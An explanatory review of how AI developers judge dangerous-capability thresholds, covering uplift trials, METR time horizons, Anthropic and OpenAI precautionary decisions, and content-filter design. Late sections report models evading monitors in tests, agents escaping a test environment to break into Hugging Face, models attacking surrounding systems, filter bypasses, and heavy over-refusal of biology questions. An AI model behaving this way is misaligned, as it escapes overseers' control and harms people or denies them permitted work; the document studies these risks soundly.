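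Researchers also disagree about why the novices failed. If the obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill, a better chatbot may not change much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. According to the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 had succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main barrier. But many of the 56 had ordered several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on work could be as high as 12 in 29, or 41 percent.

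That figure may overstate the novices' ability, because the 29 who made the right choices may also have been the more capable participants. Still, the notebooks show that many failures came from bad decisions made before the hands-on work, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that the 2025 models made. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this claim. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, many more than the planners had expected, but most participants in both groups failed at the later tasks.

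The computer-based tests produced very different results. In Zhang's study, novices were about four times as accurate when they had a model. The two results don't contradict each other, because solving a problem accurately is different from succeeding at laboratory work, but they show how much a finding can depend on the choice of proxy.

Laboratory trials are also slow. The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone applying the results to that model had to guess how much difference it would have made, and a repeat trial would have the same problem.

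### A Bayesian network for cyber thresholds

For cyberattacks, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to replace the experts' informal reading with explicit probabilities. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity with a few possible states, and an arrow runs from each node to the nodes whose probabilities depend on it.

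They sketch a network for phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to steal passwords or spread malicious software. Its nodes include how well AI writes and how good email filters are, and its final node is whether an employee opens the malicious email. A smaller version with mostly invented numbers shows how the method works.

The builders first need the probability that an AI-written message is as good as a human expert's. They ask several specialists and combine the answers into one estimate, say 60 percent. They then give that estimate a weight, which treats it as if it came from a certain number of observations and reflects how confident the specialists are. With a weight of 10, it counts as 6 expert-quality messages out of 10. If testers then have the model write 40 messages and judge 36 to be of expert quality, the updated probability is

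(6 + 36) / (10 + 40) = 84 percent.

The builders also need a probability for each combination of message and filter:

| Message | Filter | Chance that the employee opens the email |
|---|---|---|
| Expert quality | Weak | 54% |
| Expert quality | Strong | 10% |
| Ordinary | Weak | 12% |
| Ordinary | Strong | 2% |

Jackson and colleagues cite click rates of 54 percent for AI-automated phishing and 12 percent for traditional phishing. If 70 percent of employees have strong filters, the chance that someone opens an expert-quality message is 0.3 × 54 + 0.7 × 10 = 23.2 percent. For an ordinary message, it is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5 percent. Weighting these by the quality of the messages gives 0.84 × 23.2 + 0.16 × 5, or about 20.3 percent.

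A full network would combine many such calculations to produce probabilities for states such as "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable". Its users would update it when new evidence arrived. They could also vary one input at a time to see which inputs affect the result most, and set warning levels for those. In the small example, giving strong filters to 90 percent of employees instead of 70 percent would lower the result to about 13 percent.

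The specialists' confidence can still decide the finding. Suppose a regulator has said that anything above 18 percent is intolerable. The model, at 20.3 percent, exceeds that limit. But if the builders had given the specialists' estimate a weight of 100, the same results from the 40 test messages would have led to a probability of (60 + 36) / (100 + 40), or 69 percent, and a final figure of 17.5 percent, which is below the limit.

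Other choices are harder to put in a formula, such as which nodes to include and whether two states are enough to describe an email filter. In the example, testers graded exactly what the node described. But a developer is more likely to have a score from a hacking exercise, and Jackson and colleagues say that no standard method exists for turning such scores into probabilities. They add that evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and that industry reports may exaggerate some threats because fear helps sell security products. There is also no record of intolerable AI risks to check the network's output against. They call deciding where to put the "Intolerable" line "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

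The networks built so far are only small illustrations, but writing the probabilities down would still help people find where they disagree. Two experts who argue about whether a model gives "sufficient" help could find that they differ only about how many companies have good filters, which they can look up. The method suits cyberattacks better than biological weapons because companies and governments already collect data on cyber incidents.

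### Why research ability is getting harder to measure

For automated AI research, the best-known proxy is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reported that the model abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

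Part of the difficulty is that timing people on long tasks is expensive. When METR (2026) updated its older task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. There were also fewer and fewer tasks that models couldn't do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a tripwire is set at 40 hours, as in the earlier example, this estimate can neither show that the model has crossed the threshold nor rule it out.

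The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Such an error matters more for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold than for forecasting the pace of progress.

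A safety margin expressed as a multiple of task length can give a developer plenty of warning at one point on the scale and very little at another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are ten-fold increases.

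Most of METR's measurements also concern work that a program or a clear rule can score. Researchers spend much of their time on work that can't be scored this way, such as deciding which question to pursue. The November update included some tasks of this second kind. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which drew on a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

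Those results are evidence that models cannot yet replace research staff. But the score on such a task is an expert's opinion, so evaluators can no longer separate the measured result from someone's interpretation of it. A different panel might have found one of the evaluations useful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research.

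METR has begun to try more direct methods. Its *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes, describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of working time to make the same model-training program run faster. The design is close to that of the wet-lab trial, except that the comparison is with an earlier model. The pilot can therefore measure how much more the new model helps than the old one, but not how much faster people work with AI than without it.

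Evaluators can also observe how researchers work inside a company, as METR did at Anthropic in October 2026. This gave METR evidence that no benchmark could provide, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR got from the evidence to its published conclusions about acceleration.

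## What developers do when they cannot tell

A criminal court acquits when the evidence is inconclusive, because the prosecution bears the burden of proof. A tripwire needs a similar default for borderline cases, and a developer can place the burden on either side. A developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous carries on as before if somebody has to show that it is dangerous, and adds safeguards or stops if somebody has to show that it is safe.

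Until late February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to strengthen its protections when a model reached a threshold, and also when the company had not yet established that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, but OpenAI has several times added them without finding that a model had done so.

After choosing a default, a developer must still decide how strong the proof has to be. Suppose staff put the chance that a model meets the trigger condition at 30 percent. If the tripwire fires only when staff show danger, defined as a chance above 50 percent, it does not fire. If it fires unless staff show safety, defined as a chance below 5 percent, it does. But if any chance below 50 percent counts as showing safety, the tripwire again does not fire, and the two defaults are the same rule. A developer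 can therefore keep a cautious policy on paper and lose most of the caution by accepting weak evidence of safety.

### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

Anthropic's weapons threshold in May 2025 covered models able to "significantly assist" people with a basic technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without deciding whether the model met this threshold.

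Most of the evidence came from comparing Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had judged far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus. It also behaved more worryingly when experts tried to get dangerous help from it, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic left it under the older protections.

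A model can outscore a safe one without being dangerous, so these comparisons were weak evidence that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. They were better evidence that Anthropic could not clear Opus 4 for the reasons it had cleared Sonnet 3.7. Because Anthropic had to show that the model was safe, this was enough to justify stricter safeguards.

Anthropic had also made the decision easier for itself. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to prepare the stricter protections for its next top model whether or not it had found them necessary by then, so that it would have them ready early and could start finding their faults. By May the company had classifiers that could block dangerous answers and more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the model's weights. It released Opus 4 with these in place, without having to pause.

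The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. They added moderately to computing costs, and Anthropic expected them to block some legitimate requests.

Anthropic said it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return to the older protections if the model turned out not to need the stricter ones. Nine months later, its top model still had the stricter protections. Anthropic had applied this third level of protection without being sure that Opus 4 needed it, but its policy still required it to rule out the need for the fourth.

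### OpenAI's High ratings

OpenAI published its approach to biology, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, in June 2025, before it had a model to apply it to. The company said it expected coming models to reach its High level. It conceded that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, but did not think it acceptable to wait for an attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had prepared, and it was already running early versions of the safeguards on models it considered below High.

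A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI launched the product with safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that these included refusing requests that might be meant to help produce a bioweapon and flagging potentially unsafe ones for expert review.

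OpenAI then carried the rating over from model to model, repeating the "definitive evidence" sentence almost word for word for GPT-5. In February 2026 it was still treating new models as High in biology, and the test results were still mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that all the models compared beat the median expert's 22.1 percent on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. On another set, about errors in published laboratory procedures, all of them fell short of the median expert's 42 percent. Together, these results could not prove that the models were dangerous or that they were safe.

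For cyberattacks, OpenAI had a more explicit procedure. It looked at past incidents that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required skill at finding advanced exploits, at automating an attack from start to finish, and at working consistently. It gave each skill a benchmark and a minimum score, which it calls a canary threshold:

- Professional-level hacking puzzles tested whether a model could find and exploit flaws.
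- CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, tested whether it could do so consistently.
- A simulated network tested whether it could carry out a whole operation.

OpenAI considers passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model that fails any of them is below High. Passing all three does not settle the question, because the puzzles follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated network has no defenders who might notice an intruder. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first to pass all three. OpenAI treated it as High while stating that it could not be certain the model had High-level capabilities.

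This procedure sets a rule for how the company responds when a model fails or passes a test, even if a pass proves little. Outsiders can check whether the company followed it. But the rule can give a small difference in scores a large effect. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it wasn't consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the benchmark for consistency, that model scored 87 percent and the new one scored 90 percent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. The new model also had to pass the simulated-network test, so the rating did not depend on those attempts alone.

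Outside testing suggested that the rating was cautious. *Model Evaluation*, by the security firm Irregular, found GPT-5.3-Codex strong on narrow, well-defined tasks but weak at long-term planning and adapting to a changing scenario. The model completed none of the scenarios in the CyScenarioBench benchmark. Irregular described High as a "conservative deployment posture" that canary thresholds can trigger.

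OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), although the company's own documents said only that it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI released the model with automated monitoring and reserved advanced capabilities for trusted users. A legal dispute later arose over whether the company had done everything its framework required for a High model.

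### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of sixteen

The same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after reaching the opposite kind of finding. A model would cross the threshold at issue, called AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate" the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. (Anthropic replaced it later that month with the threshold for doubled progress.)

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the automated tests were no longer useful for ruling this out, because the model had roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set for that purpose. In one test, it sped up a piece of machine-learning code 427-fold, and Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. It did this with an experimental set of supporting tools that more than doubled its result under the standard setup, so the standard tests might have understated its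 ability.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The main question was whether better tools and three months' work could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Five people initially gave answers suggesting that the model could meet the threshold, but some of their other answers didn't fit. For example, they doubted that it could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

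| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | After Anthropic contacted the five |
|---|---|---|
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Unlikely within three months (below 50 percent) | 11 | 15 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

The system card gives the result as 0 of 16. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (April 2026), which assessed the company's February report, disclosed the respondent in the last row. Anthropic had told METR that this respondent "was clearly answering something different", but METR did not think that justified counting the answer as a no.

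It was reasonable to ask people about answers that contradicted each other, but Anthropic followed up only with those who had said the model might be ready, so the number of yes answers could fall but not rise. Nobody asked the other eleven whether they had imagined a harder threshold than the real one. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it warned that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. The form wasn't neutral either, since one table was headed with a request for capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

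A more serious problem was that the lowest answer, "Unlikely", covered any chance below 50 percent. Fifteen people who put the chance at 40 percent would have ticked the same box as fifteen who put it at 1 percent. Their answers can show that the threshold was probably not met, but not that the model was sufficiently far below it, which Anthropic's default required. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people write in any figure. It also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, because its own trials had found that developers misjudge how much AI affects their work. Respondents' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 had raised their own output ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, which gives some idea of the difficulty.

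Still, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible claim that the model had automated a field of research. Most of that use came after Anthropic made its finding. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but it rested mainly on a survey that could not establish it.

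The staff's written comments were more informative than the count. Several thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job and reported that, with some human help, it sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day. They also reported that it struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new and to keep track of large codebases. The developer can ask about these weaknesses again in a later survey.

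Anthropic acknowledged that the decision was close. It said its case for ruling out the threshold was more tenuous than for any previous model and that it was in a "gray zone". On its policy page, Anthropic said that such findings required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Because of that, Anthropic had already arranged for less to depend on such judgments. When it released the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model that exceeded it, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold, it would have had to apply the stricter security standard, which the model was already running under, and make a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published on 10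 February, after the model's release, was meant to supply that case and put the risk at "very low but not negligible". The staff survey therefore determined what Anthropic said about the model's ability but made little difference to the protections.

No such arrangement covered the next weapons threshold, which Anthropic also had to rule out. In one trial, biology experts used the model to write a laboratory procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus, and assessors counted up to 18 possible critical errors. Anthropic had previously said that an average below 4.5 errors would be an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulty of doing a complex procedure in a real laboratory. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the change made no difference this time, but a later model that averaged three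 would set off only the old warning. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, while acknowledging "a substantial degree of uncertainty about the rule-out".

### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI faced a more expensive decision in August 2026, when it had to judge whether Astra, an unreleased model it was testing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can either build exploits for unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention or carry out novel attacks given only a high-level goal.

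On 7 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, from preliminary results and expert opinion. It moved the model into more isolated environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of its work as an agent. It also paused internal activities involving Astra, except those that already met the new security requirements.

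*OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), published by the news site The Next Web, suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down over what its own model could do. OpenAI did not fully halt development, however. Under its April 2025 framework, the company must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. One could argue that this rule didn't yet apply, because OpenAI hadn't found that Astra was Critical. One could also argue that the requirements announced on 7 August specified those safeguards and controls, in which case OpenAI met the condition for continuing on the same day it announced that it was unsure whether Astra was Critical. OpenAI did not say which reading it had followed.

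OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the much better evidence the company had by 1 September. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have learned the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to gain full control of it. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

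Unlike a biology score, a working attack on a real browser is an instance of the dangerous ability itself. Deciding whether the condition was met still required some judgment. OpenAI described successes against a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, and a strict reader could question whether those amount to "many" critical systems. The company also restated the condition more loosely, as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs occasional help from a person meets that description but not the original one. OpenAI resolved both doubts in favour of firing the tripwire.

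OpenAI then had to judge another contested condition, whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and concluded that they did. In one set of requests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had other protections in addition to the refusals. In tests that tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, Sol tried this 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also added a monitor that can stop the model's unauthorised actions.

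On 3 September OpenAI released the model broadly, as GPT-6 Astra, while initially limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and that it sometimes succeeded when testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings complicate the case for release, though OpenAI noted that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions. Deciding how much weight to give each result requires judgment, as the capability finding did.

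A separate pause, easily confused with these events, followed an earlier cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then stopped certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened its training infrastructure. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. An incident that had already happened triggered this pause, so nobody had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

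### When caution was cheap

| Case | Finding | Result of the doubt | What stopped | How long the response lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | Not ruled out | Safeguards added | Nothing | Still in force for Anthropic's top model nine months later |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | No definitive evidence | Safeguards added | Nothing | Carried over to later models |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber | Not ruled out | Safeguards added | Nothing | OpenAI strengthened them with later launches |
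| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | Not crossed | Sabotage report written anyway | Nothing | Promised for later frontier models too |
| Astra, cyber | Not ruled out, then crossed | Security tightened, some work paused | Some internal work, parts of the release | 27 days from announcement to release |

In four of the five cases, the developer could be cautious and still release its model on time. In the fifth, OpenAI delayed Astra's release, but outsiders can't tell by how long because it had not published a release date. The 27 days also included work to strengthen the safeguards, and OpenAI would presumably have done some of that work anyway.

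This is what the cost rule predicts, since a response with small downsides is worth triggering even at a low probability of danger. These downsides also depended on what the developers had done beforehand. Both companies had started building their biology safeguards before any model clearly needed them, so when the doubt arose they only had to switch them on or extend them. A company that had built nothing would have had to release an unprotected model or wait months.

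Anthropic handled uncertainty differently in its two weapons findings. In May 2025 it was uncertain about the lower threshold and applied the safeguards. In February 2026 it was uncertain about the higher one, where the response would have been far more burdensome, and found that the model had not crossed it. The evidence did differ, since 6.6 critical errors is far above 1.8 and there was no comparable result to set against the danger from Opus 4. But the written default was the same for both thresholds, and it depended on whether the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, not on how burdensome the safeguards were. If the burden of the response affects how much doubt a developer will tolerate, writing a different standard of proof for each threshold would be more honest than applying one standard unevenly.

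Astra is some evidence that developers can be cautious even when they have something to lose. OpenAI wanted to sell the model, yet it announced its doubt within a day of reaching it and later confirmed the finding on a generous reading of the threshold. But it could also expect strong evidence soon, and it controlled how much work the pause would cover.

### What precaution leaves unsolved

These cases suggest that a developer can deal with a contested threshold by always adding the safeguards when it can't rule out danger. It then doesn't need to settle whether the danger is real. This works fairly well for a single company with affordable safeguards. Anthropic never settled whether Opus 4 could significantly help someone build a weapon, but it applied the safeguards anyway.

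When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that uncertain findings had left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. A company that says "we cannot rule it out" is describing what it doesn't know, so a rival with an equally capable model can agree and still answer that nobody has shown any danger. The statement gives the rival a reason to act only if the rival already accepts that developers must show their models are safe, which is often the point in dispute. This weakness matters most where attackers can switch to a rival's model.

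The record only partly supports this reply. OpenAI adopted the same default for biology within two months of Anthropic, although neither company had proof and no law forced them to agree. Whether or not Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI, the lack of proof did not stop it. But both companies were adding safeguards they had already prepared, so their agreement is little guide to whether a rival would accept a long pause on the same evidence.

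Developers can also resolve doubts about cyberattacks through experiments that they cannot run in biology. OpenAI could let Astra attack a real browser in a closed environment and report the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can verify them independently. In less than a month, this turned "cannot rule out" into a finding that others could use. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent experiment with a pandemic virus, so the doubt in biology may last as long as the models remain in use. Developers may add safeguards each time without ever having evidence strong enough to persuade anyone who began as a sceptic.

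Precaution can make findings less informative. If a company gives the same rating to a model it knows to be dangerous and to one it merely can't clear, a government can't tell from the rating alone which of the two it is dealing with, as Altman's remark about GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates. OpenAI avoided this with Astra by publishing its doubt and its confirmation 25 days apart. A developer can also avoid it with little effort by stating, with each rating, whether it rests on a demonstrated ability or on a failure to rule one out.

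## Content filters and the labels they learn from

When a developer can't rule out that a model is dangerous and adds safeguards instead, much of the protection comes from a content filter. The filter has to classify every message as allowed or forbidden, so the borderline cases come up again as individual requests.

### From a written policy to a blocked answer

A filter starts with a written policy on what the model may and may not help with. People, or another model, produce example texts and label each one allowed or forbidden under the policy. Engineers train a classifier on these examples to give high scores to new texts that resemble the forbidden ones, then choose a cut-off. When a message or an answer scores above the cut-off, the system may block it, pass the request to a weaker model, restrict the account or send the conversation to a human reviewer, who occasionally has to consider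 reporting it to the police.

A pharmacology student might ask how a nerve agent damages the body. The policy forbids help with chemical weapons and allows medical education, and her question could fall under either. If the labellers marked most questions like hers as allowed, the classifier might score it at 0.3, and if they marked most of them as forbidden, at 0.8. If the labels were mixed, it might score 0.6, and she would get an answer if the cut-off were 0.7 but not if it were 0.5.

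People had therefore made two contested judgments before she typed anything. The labellers decided what counts as dangerous, and whoever set the cut-off decided how many students like her the company would turn away to stop one attacker.

### How a list of rules becomes a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the filters Anthropic developed against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters' policy is a "constitution" made up of a list of forbidden content and a list of allowed content. (It is separate from the better-known constitution that describes how Claude should behave.) For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.

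A model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, wrote questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team then had the examples translated, paraphrased and disguised so that the classifier would learn to recognise the content whatever the phrasing. They also added harmless text from contractors. Labellers did not have to vote on each example. To change the policy, staff edit the lists and generate new data.

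The finished system has one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer. The second classifier produces a new score with every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the cut-off.

An early prototype was very hard to get past, but it refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai. For a later version, which covered only chemical weapons, the team wrote a much longer allowed list and reset the cut-offs. With this filter, the model blocked 95 percent of a set of disguised harmful requests, compared with 14 percent without it. On 5,000 real conversations, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. It added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

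The team chose the cut-offs by first limiting wrongful refusals and then catching as many attacks as those limits allowed. The filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and at most 5 on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The first limit reflects the team's judgment of how much annoyance users should put up with, and no experiment could show that it should be 0.5 rather than 0.1 or 2.

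The scope of the policy also affects how often a filter wrongly refuses requests. Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the resulting filter wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer system, which works in two stages. The first is a probe, a check that takes very little compute and uses the numbers Claude computes internally while it writes an answer. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, which reads the question and answer together, and the system then combines the two scores. Because the probe only sends traffic to the classifier, it can be wrong fairly often without anyone being refused. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first classifier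 only checks whether a text is about a sensitive topic such as biology, which is a much less contested question than whether the text is harmful.

For a month, Anthropic ran the new system silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that it would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87 percent drop from the original system and puts the added computing cost at about 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also compared four designs, including the older one with separate classifiers for questions and answers:

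| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious bypasses found by testers | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In this comparison the older design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, because the researchers had set its cut-offs to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat. Compared with that, the newest system cut refusals by about a third, not the advertised 87 percent. Most of the 87 percent drop therefore seems to come from stricter limits on refusals, which Anthropic could also have applied to the old design. The savings in computation are much clearer. The newest system also had the lowest rate of bypasses, though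 a single bypass is too few to show that it is safer than the two systems above it in the table.

### Filters on current models

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter fires, a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said it had tuned the filters cautiously to release the model sooner, and that they fired in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

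Answering with a slightly weaker model makes a cautious cut-off easier to defend, because it inconveniences most users less than a refusal would.

But the average hides how unevenly the filters affected people. The weaker model handled most requests about biology or chemistry, so a microbiologist could hardly use Fable 5 for work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one testing firm, Artificial Analysis, saw this handover on roughly 8 percent of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

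People keep finding ways past filters, and blocking a bypass can cause more false alarms. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a classifier Anthropic added in July stopped one reported bypass in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

For biology, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology requests went to a weaker model about 85 percent less often in testing. The company deliberately kept a "safety margin" of very likely harmless content that the filter still blocks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design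 still go to the weaker model.

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, people using its coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interventions from security filters per session. This is partly because Anthropic changed the rule to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in software, though it still may not write exploits for them. A filter that correctly flagged a request to find a vulnerability in August would have been wrong to flag the same request in September. The 60 percent reduction therefore reflects both a more accurate classifier and a more permissive policy.

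Anthropic sells the same underlying model to vetted customers, with looser filters, under the name Mythos. Comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of how much the filters lower performance for everyone else. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. For the current models, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores on a test of scientific research of 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2, a gap well within the test's margin of error. Because the tests are different, these figures don't show whether the filters now lower performance less than they did.

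### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of 10 million conversations is dangerous, and a filter catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It would flag 95 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 |
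| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

Of about 10,095 flags, 95 (0.94 percent) are correct. Reviewers spending five minutes on each flag would need about 840 hours to find those 95 conversations. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05 percent would raise the share of correct flags to only 1.9 percent. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could make no more than one false alarm in about 105,000 harmless conversations.

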